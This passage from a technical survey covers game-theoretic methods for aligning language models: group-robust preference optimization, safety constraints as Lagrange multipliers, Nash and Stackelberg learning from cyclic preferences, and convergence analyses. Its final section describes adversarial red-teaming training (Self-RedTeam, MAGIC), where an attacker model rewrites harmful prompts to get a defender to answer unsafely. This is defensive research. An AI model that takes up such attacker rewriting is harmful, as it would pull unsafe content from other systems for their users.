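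Ramesh and colleagues also give a version based on identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared loss $(h-\frac{1}{2\tau})^2$. For the same disagreement, simultaneous updates now converge only if $\eta_w<2\tau^2$, or 0.02 at τ = 0.1. This limit is much lower than with the logarithmic loss because the weights respond to the size of the losses, and each group starts with a loss of 25 instead of 0.69. Updating the weights first raises the limit to 0.36 when η = 0.1.

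For log-linear policies, the IPO version can solve a weighted regression exactly at each step, which makes the policy the best reply to the current weights. In the two-group example, $u$ is then the only remaining variable. Each step multiplies it by about $1-\eta_w$, so it shrinks and can't cycle.

### Always helping the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) brings the same idea to RLHF with explicit reward models. It learns a separate reward function $r_g$ for each subpopulation and then trains a policy for the group that fares worst:

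$$\max_\pi\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

As in group-robust DPO, the adversary's best response is to put all the weight on the worst-off group. Here the KL penalty adds curvature even if the rewards have none.

An adversary could also put all the weight on the currently worst-off group at every step, instead of adjusting the weights gradually. In the two-group example, the policy would then zigzag, and with η = 0.1 it would end up alternating between about 0.05 and −0.05. Smaller policy steps shrink the zigzag. Multiplicative weights with a very large $\eta_w$ also jump almost entirely to one group, but they depend on accumulated past losses. This adversary uses only current losses, so it switches as soon as the worst-off group changes.

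Rewards and losses also measure disadvantage differently, and both are imperfect. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding a constant to one group's reward model leaves its fit unchanged but can change which group looks worst off. Losses avoid this problem but are higher for groups whose members disagree. If a group splits 60–40 on every question, even a policy that fits it perfectly has an average DPO loss of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90–10. The adversary may then put all its weight on the first group permanently, even though the policy can't fit that group any better. Training would then converge to a policy that serves the group with the noisiest data.

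### When the policy can satisfy everyone

The two-group example has a conflict because one number must serve both groups. A large network may not have this conflict. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied group distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the worst group's loss, on image and text classifiers. They found that large networks could fit the training data of every group almost perfectly. When a model's average training loss is near zero, its worst-group training loss is also near zero, so reweighting the groups could barely reduce it further. The models still performed badly on new data from some groups.

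In the example, this amounts to giving each group its own parameter. Both losses go to zero, and the group weights stop changing because no loss remains to update them. They keep whatever values they have at that point, since every set of weights is an equilibrium once all losses are zero. A flat weight curve can therefore mean either that the groups have reached a balanced compromise or that the network has memorised all their data.

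Sagawa and colleagues restored the conflict by strengthening regularization or stopping training early, so that the network could no longer fit all the training data. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. Preference fine-tuning often makes only one or a few passes over the data, which is a mild form of early stopping.

Group-robust DPO also makes conflict less likely by naming the group in the prompt. A sufficiently flexible policy can then give Nigerian and Japanese respondents different answers to the same question. One of the proofs by Ramesh and colleagues relies on the fact that, when an unrestricted policy is given the group, the worst-group problem has the same solution as the ordinary one. The weights matter only to the extent that fitting one group worsens the fit to another through shared parameters, or that training stops before the policy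 fits every group.

### Measurements since 2024

The original test used Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, and a survey of public opinion. Ramesh and colleagues took multiple-choice questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, they treated the most popular option as the preferred response and a random other option as the rejected one. After one epoch of supervised training, they compared ordinary IPO with the group-robust version over five random seeds. The robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries.

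The weights rose for the two countries on which the model had been least accurate before preference training and fell for the other three. This pattern is consistent with an adversary that settles on the hard groups. It shows no sign of cycling, but it doesn't rule out a slow cycle, since a single cycle may take a long time.

In synthetic tests with only 300 comparisons, Ramesh and colleagues also tried fixed weights that correct for group size. The fixed weights helped when one group was merely smaller, but had no effect when the groups were the same size and had different preferences. Adaptive weights helped in both cases, but offered no significant advantage when the groups were balanced and about equally hard to learn.

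A later comparison is less favourable to group weights on their own. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trains DPO against three adversaries at once. One flips a fraction of the preference labels, another perturbs the numerical representation of the prompt, and the third reweights the groups, within a limited distance of their shares in the training data. The table gives the worst-group accuracy (%) of Qwen2.5-0.5B across six groups that an automatic clustering method found in a dataset of emotional texts.

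| Training method | Test data like the training data | Group shares changed | Groups, prompts and preferences all changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Group weights only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Prompt perturbation only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| All three adversaries | 85.1 | 81.7 | 79.9 |

Group weights alone, which Jian and Yang treat as equivalent to group-robust DPO, made almost no difference, even when the shares of the groups changed. With Llama-3.2-1B, DPO and group weights alone both scored 83.4% after such a change. One possible reason is that the groups, which came from a clustering algorithm, did not have conflicting preferences. Most of the gain came from perturbing prompts.

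If the label-flipping adversary may flip a fraction $f$ of the labels, the best margin between the preferred and the rejected response is $\log\frac{1-f}{f}$, or about 2.9 at $f=0.05$. This matters for convergence because ordinary DPO, whose best margin is infinite, keeps widening the margin on comparisons it has already fitted, and its loss flattens as it does so. A finite target keeps the policy where the loss still has curvature. However, Jian and Yang do not analyse the training dynamics. Their theorem covers the exact solution, whose error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ in the size $n$ of the smallest group, whereas their algorithm returns the last iterate.

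Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) mainly address noise in the weights in *STaR-DRO*. They used no preference data. Instead, they trained models on a supervised task, labeling messages between patients and clinicians with nine categories, which served as the groups. With batches of three examples per GPU, many groups are missing from any one update, and Fodeh and colleagues argue that the standard update then makes the weights oscillate erratically. They attribute this to sampling noise, which would move the weights even if the policy did not change.

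Their method computes adversarial weights from a moving average of each group's loss and lets the weights of easy groups drop to zero. It then converts these weights into multipliers that never fall below 1, so hard groups gain emphasis without easy ones losing it. Reweighting starts only after the first of three epochs. Across four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the average F1 score for labels (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 1.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than with standard group weights. The standard weights made the three smaller models worse than ordinary fine-tuning did, by an average of 1.9 points on the main categories.

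Smoothing the losses reduces noise, but it also delays the adversary's response, and delay can cause oscillation. Suppose that in the two-group example each new loss enters the moving average with weight κ. For small steps, the players then converge only if

$$\eta_w<\eta+\kappa.$$

With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.03, the limit is 0.13, far below the limit of 1 for simultaneous updates without smoothing. Fodeh and colleagues used weight steps of at most 0.003, so delay was probably not a problem for them, although their capped multipliers make the comparison inexact.

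Weights can apply to goals as well as to people. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trains a single model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". An adversary controls a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such mixes, and shifts it towards the mixes on which the current policy performs worst. In each iteration, the adversary first updates using eight sampled responses, and then the policy trains on 64 under a KL penalty.

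With Llama-2-7B and the goals of harmlessness and helpfulness, the worst-served mix earned a return of 0.760, compared with 0.407 for the best of four other methods. For humour and helpfulness, the figures were 1.084 and 0.665. Training took 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half of what any of the other methods needed. The adaptive distribution also did at least as well as each of three fixed ones on both pairs of goals. None of the fixed distributions worked for both pairs. Sampling mostly balanced mixes was the best of them for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

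The advantage disappeared on a summarization task, where three of the four other methods did better on their worst mix. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of conflict between the goals. On the summaries, the two reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed only 26% of the time. This kind of adversary can do little when improving one goal barely worsens the other.

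Lee and colleagues give no convergence theorem and call the adversary's update a heuristic. The adversary scores responses by their approximate rank within the batch, to put the goals on a common scale. The policy trains on the raw rewards, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. Their results are for finished policies and do not show whether the adversary had stopped changing.

### Safety rules as weights

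A safety constraint produces the same kind of game. Let $r$ be a score for helpfulness and $c$ a score for safety, shifted so that zero is the required level. The developer wants the most helpful policy for which the average of $c$ is at least zero. The standard approach adds a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda\ge0$ on the safety score:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,c(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

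If the policy violates the constraint, the adversary gains by raising λ, which makes safety count for more. If the policy is safer than required, the adversary lowers λ. At equilibrium, the policy meets the constraint and λ is just large enough to keep it there. Unlike group weights, multipliers need not sum to one, so λ can keep growing as long as the policy violates the constraint. The constraint applies only on average, so a policy could satisfy it by being very safe on most prompts and unsafe on a few.

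*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains language models this way, using a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It alternates a few policy-gradient steps on the combined score with an update of the multiplier. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that such methods have no guarantee that the last iterate converges.

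Their remedy makes both players optimistic. The policy and the multiplier each take a provisional step based on the opponent's previous provisional step, then an actual step based on the opponent's new one. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin, that scores are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability. With suitable step sizes, the last iterate then converges linearly to the solution, as measured by the KL divergence of the policy and the squared error of the multipliers. The limit solves the problem with its KL term included, which is the problem the developer set out to solve, so the penalty introduces no bias. For a neural network, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

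### A motivating example without its KL term

Li and colleagues motivate the method with the matrix version of the one-number game, $x^\top Ay$, where plain simultaneous steps diverge. That game has no KL term, and neither player has curvature. They conclude that plain methods may also fail in constrained RLHF, where the policy has curvature but the multiplier does not. Du and Hu prove that curvature on one side can be enough for convergence if the step sizes are right.

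Their second example includes the KL term, so it allows a direct test. The policy chooses between two responses. The first has helpfulness 1 and safety score −0.7, and the second has helpfulness 0 and safety score 0.3, so the policy may give the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference gives it exactly that often, and τ = 0.05. The solution is to stay at the reference with λ = 1.

Let $\eta_\lambda$ be the multiplier's step size, and let the policy take natural-gradient steps, which move its log-odds directly. Near the solution, simultaneous updates have the determinant

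$$1-\eta\tau+\eta\,\eta_\lambda\mathrm{Var}(c),$$

where Var(c) is the variance of the safety score across the policy's responses, here 0.21. The players converge if

$$\eta_\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(c)<\tau,$$

so the multiplier's step must be below about 0.24. Li and colleagues set both steps to 0.6. Plain simultaneous updates therefore do diverge in their example, in agreement with the oscillations they plot, but a smaller step for the multiplier would fix this. So would taking turns.

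| Method, with policy step 0.6 | Multiplier step | Change in distance per step, near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, no KL term | 0.6 | +3.7% |
| Both at once | 0.6 | +2.3% |
| Both at once | 0.1 | −0.9% |
| Policy first, then the multiplier | 0.6 | −1.5% |
| Prediction for the multiplier only | 0.6 | −1.3% |
| Prediction for both, as in Li and colleagues | 0.6 | −5.8% |

The plain method can be made to work, but there is a good case for the optimistic method because it is clearly the fastest of these. The order of updates matters too. In the general framework that Li and colleagues use to describe Safe RLHF and its relatives, the multiplier update uses the newly updated policy. This corresponds to the fourth row, which converges. In their motivating example, both players update at once.

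These percentages hold only near the solution, and the policy can swing much more widely early in training. Suppose the players in this example start at the reference with λ = 0 and update simultaneously with a step size of 0.6. After six steps the policy gives the unsafe response 82% of the time, because the multiplier has only just become large enough to reduce that share. After 16 steps the share is below 2%, because the multiplier has overshot. A developer could ship either policy, depending only on when training stops.

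The experiment on a real language model started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and used the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF and about 27,000 training prompts. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the plain method unstable. With these step sizes, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and earned competitive rewards, while the plain version ended up less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored higher for both helpfulness and safety, as measured by the same two models used in its training.

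The experiment doesn't test everything the theorem covers, because only the multiplier used an optimistic update, while the policy trained with ordinary clipped policy-gradient steps. In the two-response example, using the prediction only for the multiplier works about as well as updating the policy first, since both let the multiplier respond to where the policy is about to be. The results show that a prediction that takes little compute makes training more tolerant of large steps, but not whether the plain method would have done as well with a smaller multiplier step.

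Developers can also avoid the game entirely. For any fixed λ the best policy has a closed form, the same exponential reweighting of the reference as in ordinary RLHF. Substituting it into the objective leaves a function of λ alone,

$$D(\lambda)=\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(r(x,y)+\lambda c(x,y))/\tau}\big],$$

which is convex. A developer can minimise it using responses sampled from the reference policy, then fix λ and train the language model once against a constant target. Li and colleagues classify this as a one-shot method and object that a real network may not reach the closed-form policy. If it falls short, the multiplier will be slightly wrong for the model that results, and no later update will correct it.

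## Preferences that form cycles and the search for an equilibrium policy

When people disagree, there may be no response that a majority prefers to every other. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preference forms a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, and a policy that keeps moving towards whatever beats it can cycle forever.

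### A policy that competes with itself

No reward model can represent this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model instead. It reads two responses and predicts the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then compete for the higher win rate:

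$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The two players' win rates add up to one, so subtracting ½ from each makes the game zero-sum. The game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same responses under the same rules. Its value is therefore a win rate of ½, and both players can use the same equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the example above, this policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy that loses 60% of the time to its strongest opponent has a duality gap of 0.2.

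The equilibrium policy also changes more smoothly than a reward-maximising policy when the mix of people in the sample changes. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people who each care about one pair of responses and are indifferent between the others. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the sample, maximising a fitted reward without a KL penalty always produces the first response. At 36%, 32% and 32%, it always produces the second. The equilibrium probabilities of the three responses only move from 35%, 35% and 30% to 32%, 32% and 36%.

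Because the game is symmetric, two players that start with the same policy and update at the same time remain identical, so a developer can save memory by training one network to play both sides. However, this kind of self-play can't use turn-taking, which stopped the outward drift in the one-number game. Without a penalty, it amounts to simultaneous multiplicative weights, which spirals away from a mixed equilibrium.

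### When repeated rounds of training are unstable

Developers often train in rounds: they sample responses from the current model, collect comparisons, fine-tune, and start again. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this loop for IPO, assuming that each round reaches its exact optimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\rho}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\rho}\,e^{P(y\succ\mu_t)/\tau},\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

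Here ρ is the share of the reference that the developer refreshes from the current model, and λ is the share of the data sampled from that model. The rest of the data comes from a fixed source $\pi_0$.

Take rock-paper-scissors preferences, where each response beats the next with probability ½ + $a$, and let both the fixed reference and the fixed data source be the even mix. Near that mix, each round multiplies a small displacement of the log-probabilities by $\rho\pm i\,a\lambda/(\sqrt3\,\tau)$. The imaginary part rotates the policy around the equilibrium, and the swings grow if

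$$\rho^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1.$$

Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy converges from any starting point, for any preferences, if

$$\rho+\frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\|\tilde P\|<1,$$

where $\tilde P$ is the matrix of win probabilities minus ½ and $\|\tilde P\|$ is its largest singular value, equal to $a\sqrt3$ in this example. For λ = 1, the two conditions give these thresholds:

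| Win rate of each response over the next | ρ | Unstable if τ is below | Convergence proved if τ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% ($a$ = 1/6) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 67% | 0.9 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| 90% ($a$ = 0.4) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.53 | 3.46 |
| Any | 1 | Always unstable | Never |

Far from equilibrium, the swings can become extreme. Suppose the win rate is 90%, τ = 0.1, ρ = 0 and λ = 1, and the first policy gives the three responses 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. After four rounds, one response has 96% of the probability. After that, the dominant response changes every round and has about 98% of the probability each time, so the model a developer ships depends on the round in which training stops.

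A larger ρ makes things worse because it weakens the pull towards the fixed reference. A KL penalty of weight τ towards the mixed reference equals a penalty of weight ρτ towards the current policy plus one of weight (1−ρ)τ towards the fixed reference. The penalty towards the current policy only limits the size of each step. At ρ = 0.9 and τ = 0.53, the weight towards the fixed reference is only 0.053. Sampling part of the data from a fixed source also helps, and λ = ½ halves every threshold in the table. However, the policy is then partly replying to an opponent that never changes, so it generally settles somewhere other than the equilibrium.

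Iterated training is unstable at ρ = 1. Perolat and colleagues also move the anchor, but their method converges because it solves the whole penalised game before each move. Each new policy is therefore a reply to itself, whereas in iterated training it is a reply to the previous policy. In the 67% cycle at τ = 0.1, iterated training with ρ = λ = 1 multiplies small swings by 1.39 every round, while solving the game each round would divide them by the same factor.

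Consistent preferences produce the opposite failure. Chen and colleagues consider strongly transitive preferences, in which the responses form a ranking and each response's win rate is at least as high against a lower-ranked rival as against a higher-ranked one. The Bradley–Terry model always has this property. With ρ = 1, the policy ends up giving the top response every time. With ρ below 1, its probability of giving the top response can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by making λ/(τ(1−ρ)) large enough.

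The collapse occurs even with two responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first, and τ = 0.1. Each round adds 1 to the log-odds of that response. With a fixed reference, the log-odds stay at 1, so the policy gives the first response 73% of the time. At ρ = 0.9 they approach 10, which corresponds to a probability above 99.99%. At ρ = 1 they grow without limit, and the policy converges to always giving the first response, which the other 40% of people like less.

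Chen and colleagues tested both failures on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of 35,331 responses that people rated on several attributes. For each prompt they took four responses, picked a random attribute for every pair, and turned the difference in ratings into a win probability. Cycles can arise because one pair is compared on helpfulness and the next on brevity. Filtering left 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They ran 3,000 rounds of the formula on each case and trained no language model.

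On the cyclic cases, the average size of the oscillations grew with both ρ and λ/τ, though it varied widely from case to case. Larger values of either drove the policy towards a single response on the transitive cases. One plotted example is hard to reconcile with the theory because it shows persistent oscillation at ρ = 0.9 and λ/τ = 0.4, where small oscillations among four responses should shrink by at least 6% a round. A parallel analysis of DPO leads to the same two failures.

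### How often preferences cycle

The HelpSteer counts don't measure how common cycles are, because the random choice of attributes creates cycles and the filter removes many other cases. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) counted cycles more directly in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained five reward models on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, simplicity and brevity. For each prompt, they took 20 responses, five from each of four language models, and compared each pair by a majority vote of the reward models. The majority preferences contained at least one cycle on 57% of the prompts.

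The figure appears to be much lower with a different judge. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested PairRM, a model that scores each response in light of the competing one, on real model outputs. Only 1.4% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model missed PairRM's win probabilities by about 3 percentage points on average.

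These results are more compatible than they look. A set of 20 responses contains 1,140 triples, so if 1.4% of triples are cyclic, a set has about 16 cyclic triples on average. Most sets can therefore contain a cycle even when only a small share of triples are cyclic. Neither study counted human votes directly. The reward models that Pásztor and colleagues used agreed with held-out human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time, so some of the cycles they found may come from model error.

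Convergence depends more on which responses form a cycle than on how many cycles there are. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, even if weaker responses form a cycle. The equilibrium is mixed only when the strongest responses form a cycle, and the players can then keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. Neither the 57% figure nor the 1.4% figure distinguishes cycles among the strongest responses from cycles among weaker ones.

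A small error in one win rate can also create or remove such a cycle. In an example of the type Ahmed and colleagues study, response 1 beats response 2 by 52% to 48%, while 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 by 80% to 20%. The equilibrium policy gives responses 1 and 2 about 48% of the time each. If response 1 really wins only 48% of the time against response 2, then response 2 beats both others and the equilibrium policy always gives it. To address this, Ahmed and colleagues add an adversary that can alter the win rates within a budget. Their method raised the worst-case value in each of 60 small games of this type when tested at the budget used in training. Their convergence theorem covers the average iterate.

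Further evidence comes from preference models that include a cyclic part. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, write the log-odds that one response beats another as

$$s(y,y')=r(y)-r(y')+c(y,y'),$$

where $r$ is an ordinary score and $c$ is meant to capture what no ranking can express. On RewardBench 2, a test of whether a model can pick the best of several responses, the cyclic part raised accuracy over a plain reward model from 55.9% to 57.6% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 70.1% to 71.0% with an 8-billion one. These gains are weak evidence of real cycles. The test mostly asks for a single best answer, and Huang and colleagues note that their cyclic part may also absorb some of the ranking. They did test on genuine cycles, but constructed those themselves.

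### Four algorithms for finding the equilibrium

A natural baseline is mirror descent, in which the policy replies to itself under a fixed KL penalty:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}.$$

This is the iterated training above with ρ = 1 − ητ and λ = 1, and 1/η in place of that formula's τ. In the 90% cycle at τ = 0.1, it converges for any η below about 3.2. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) lists only an average-iterate guarantee for it. But apart from a rescaled step size, the update is magnetic mirror descent with a fixed anchor, so a theorem of Sokota and colleagues, restated in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), also guarantees that the last iterate converges when the steps are small enough.

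**Nash-MD**, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, trains the policy against a mix of itself and the reference, $\tilde\pi_t\propto\pi_t^{1-\eta\tau}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\eta\tau}$, which dampens the opponent's swings as well. In the same 90% cycle, it converges for every η below 10. With a constant step size, though, it generally settles somewhere other than the penalised equilibrium, because the policy is still training against the mix rather than against itself. According to Zhou and colleagues, the error bound contains a term of order η/τ, so the proved rate is about 1/T after tuning the step size.

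**Nash-EMA** uses a moving average of the policy's past parameters as the opponent. The idea comes from fictitious play, in which each player replies to the other's average behaviour so far. For a tabular policy trained on a cycle with small steps, we can calculate that the policy converges at every averaging speed only if τ exceeds $a/(2\sqrt3)$, or about 0.115 for the 90% cycle. At τ = 0.1, it spirals outwards if the average's memory is between one third and three times the penalty's memory of 1/(ητ) steps. Playing against an average can therefore cause instability that the plain baseline would not have with equally small steps.

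**Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO)** seeks an equilibrium of the original game. Wang and colleagues reset the anchor as Perolat and colleagues do, and prove convergence without giving an overall rate. To save memory, their practical version instead uses one frozen copy of the policy as both reference and opponent, and replaces the copy after a set number of updates. The policy thus learns to beat a fixed opponent while staying near it. For exact policies, this is iterated training with ρ = λ = 1, which is unstable on a rock-paper-scissors cycle for every τ.

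**Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)** keeps the anchor fixed and takes a trial step before each update. Zhou and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update, where η is the step size and τ is the penalty weight. To get within a gap of ε in the original game, they start from a uniform reference and set τ to ε/(4 log n), where n is the number of responses. The number of updates needed is then proportional to 1/(ηε), up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires η to be below 1/(2n), which is 0.005 for 100 responses and practically zero if the responses include all possible text.

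As in the one-number game, sampling noise adds a constant that smaller steps do not reduce. With 100 responses and τ = 0.1, keeping that constant below 0.1 takes about 570 comparisons per response in each half of every update. Each half can be a single gradient step on a version of the IPO loss, which is a practical advantage over several rival methods that have to solve an inner optimisation problem at every update. With a language model, that problem can only be solved approximately.

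Zhou and colleagues compared most of these methods by training Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on safety prompts with τ = 0.1. The judge was another copy of the model, trained on human preference data. The last column gives the win rates of each method's two best checkpoints over the reference policy.

| Method | Opponent in each update | Last iterate, for exact policies | Win rate over reference |
|---|---|---|---|
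| Mirror descent | The current policy | Linear to the penalised equilibrium, if steps are small | 72.8%, 71.8% |
| Nash-MD | Mix of current policy and reference | Penalised equilibrium, at a rate of about 1/T | 72.8%, 72.9% |
| Nash-EMA | Moving average of past policies | On the cycle, depends on τ and the averaging speed | Not in this comparison |
| MPO | A frozen copy, in the practical version | Original equilibrium, if each penalised game is solved | 71.9%, 70.2% |
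| EGPO | The policy after a trial step | Linear to the penalised equilibrium; gap ε in the original after about 1/ε updates | 76.9%, 77.4% |

EGPO's checkpoints also beat those of mirror descent 56–58% of the time and those of Nash-MD 53–56%. They beat MPO's only 51–53% of the time, which could be due to chance with 100 test prompts. The same judge provided the training signal and decided these comparisons.

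Implementation affected the results more than the choice of theorem did. Nash-MD trained with a policy gradient reached only 55% against the reference, 18 points below the version trained with the IPO loss. Munos and colleagues had earlier tested policy-gradient versions of Nash-MD and Nash-EMA on summarization, with a large language model as judge, and considered the results promising.

Wang and colleagues report steady gains for MPO in their own tests. With Gemma-2B, an automatic harm score on one set of safety prompts fell from 6.4 before training to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 over three rounds. Training on the same number of prompts without replacing the opponent lowered the score only to −4.2. With Llama-3-8B, the average score on six general benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds.

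They also found that moving the reference policy works better than keeping it fixed, and took this as confirmation that MPO gets closer to the original equilibrium. A simpler explanation is that a moving reference lets the policy move further from its starting point. If safer answers consistently win, moving further improves the score whether or not the method would converge when preferences form a cycle.

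### Looking for the cycle in training runs

None of these language-model experiments shows a baseline that cycles. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the problem in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, where the duality gap of standard learning methods stays large. They also give a small illustration in which mirror descent without a penalty circles the equilibrium. In Zhou and colleagues' run, mirror descent's win rate over the reference rose from 55.5% after one epoch to 72.8% after six, then stayed between 70% and 72%.

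That plateau doesn't rule out a cycle, because a policy's win rate against a fixed opponent can stay flat while the policy cycles. With rock-paper-scissors preferences, for example, every policy has a win rate of exactly one half against an opponent that plays all three options equally often. Matches between checkpoints from the same run would be more informative, but the published tournament pairs only checkpoints from different methods.

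A cycle seems unlikely in that run because the baseline had a fixed penalty and the learning rate shrank during training. The judge's preferences between whole policies also look nearly consistent. Zhou and colleagues call them non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD head to head but scores lower than Nash-MD against the reference. That result is hard to reconcile with a single score for each model, but it isn't a cycle, and the six trained methods and the reference can be ranked in a single order.

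Other runs may be too short to reveal a cycle. Huang and colleagues use self-play preference optimization (SPPO), whose update is multiplicative weights with no fixed anchor, for three rounds. Near the equilibrium of the 67% cycle, a full turn takes about eight rounds with a per-round penalty of 0.1 and about 65 with a penalty of 1. We would see three rounds of improving scores at the start of such a turn, but we would also see them if there were no cycle.

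### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues avoid the mixed equilibrium by changing the rules of the game. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, a leader gives a response $y$, and a follower sees it before giving its own response $y'$:

$$\max_\pi\min_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid y)}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

with a KL penalty for each player. The follower learns to improve on the response in front of it, and the leader learns to give responses that are hard to improve on.

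The three approaches can produce different policies from the same preferences. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 60%. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, because B has the highest average win rate, and RLHF without a penalty would always give B. The Nash equilibrium gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The Stackelberg leader always gives A, because A loses its worst matchup by a smaller margin than B or C loses theirs.

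Sequential play also removes the usual cause of cycling. The best reply to a given response doesn't depend on how often the leader gives it, so the follower faces a fixed target for every $y$. Once the follower has learned its replies, the leader faces a fixed reward too. The exact game therefore reduces to two ordinary RLHF problems, solved one after the other, each with a closed-form solution. Pásztor and colleagues instead update both players at once, with a larger step size for the follower so it can keep up. They claim convergence only for the average iterate and leave the last iterate as an open problem. In their language-model version, a single network plays both roles under different prompts, so a change in one role can still disturb the other.

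They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 1,000 steps, using the five-attribute judge whose preferences formed cycles on 57% of prompts. The leader effectively tied with a model trained by the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The follower's revisions beat that model in 59% of comparisons and the leader's first answers in 60.5%, but they require generating a second response. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with.

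Pásztor and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. The win rate, corrected for length, rose from 9% for the starting model to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. On a test of following exact instructions, the leader improved from 67% to 72%, but the follower fell to 62%. They saw a similar drop when they gave the starting model the follower's prompt, and suggest that the longer context may be responsible.

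## Training against an attacker that also learns

In safety training, the defender is also a follower, because it reads the attacker's prompt before it answers. This order of play makes it possible to prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe, and removes the usual reason for two players to cycle. Yet attack success still rises and falls during training runs, and the attacks tend to become more similar.

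### One round of attack and defence

In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, each round starts from a seed prompt that is either openly harmful or a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. The attacker rewrites the seed, and the defender answers the result. A separate classifier, the judge, then labels the rewritten prompt and the answer as harmful or harmless and decides whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for complying with harmless ones. Without harmless seeds, it could win by refusing everything. The attacker earns the negative of the defender's points, plus bonuses for format and for keeping the seed's intent.

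Half of the seed prompts skip the attacker and go to the defender unchanged, so the defender keeps training on ordinary requests. Both players reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning. Because one network plays both roles with opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical. A KL penalty with τ = 0.01 keeps the network close to its starting point.

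*MAGIC* uses two networks instead, on the grounds that opposite goals pull shared parameters in conflicting directions. It trains the defender for 15 steps against a frozen attacker, then the attacker for 15 steps against a frozen defender, and repeats this cycle without a KL penalty.

### Why a defender at equilibrium is safe

Liu and colleagues analyse an idealised game in which an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores exactly 0. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the judge scores the defender's answer to every possible prompt as safe.

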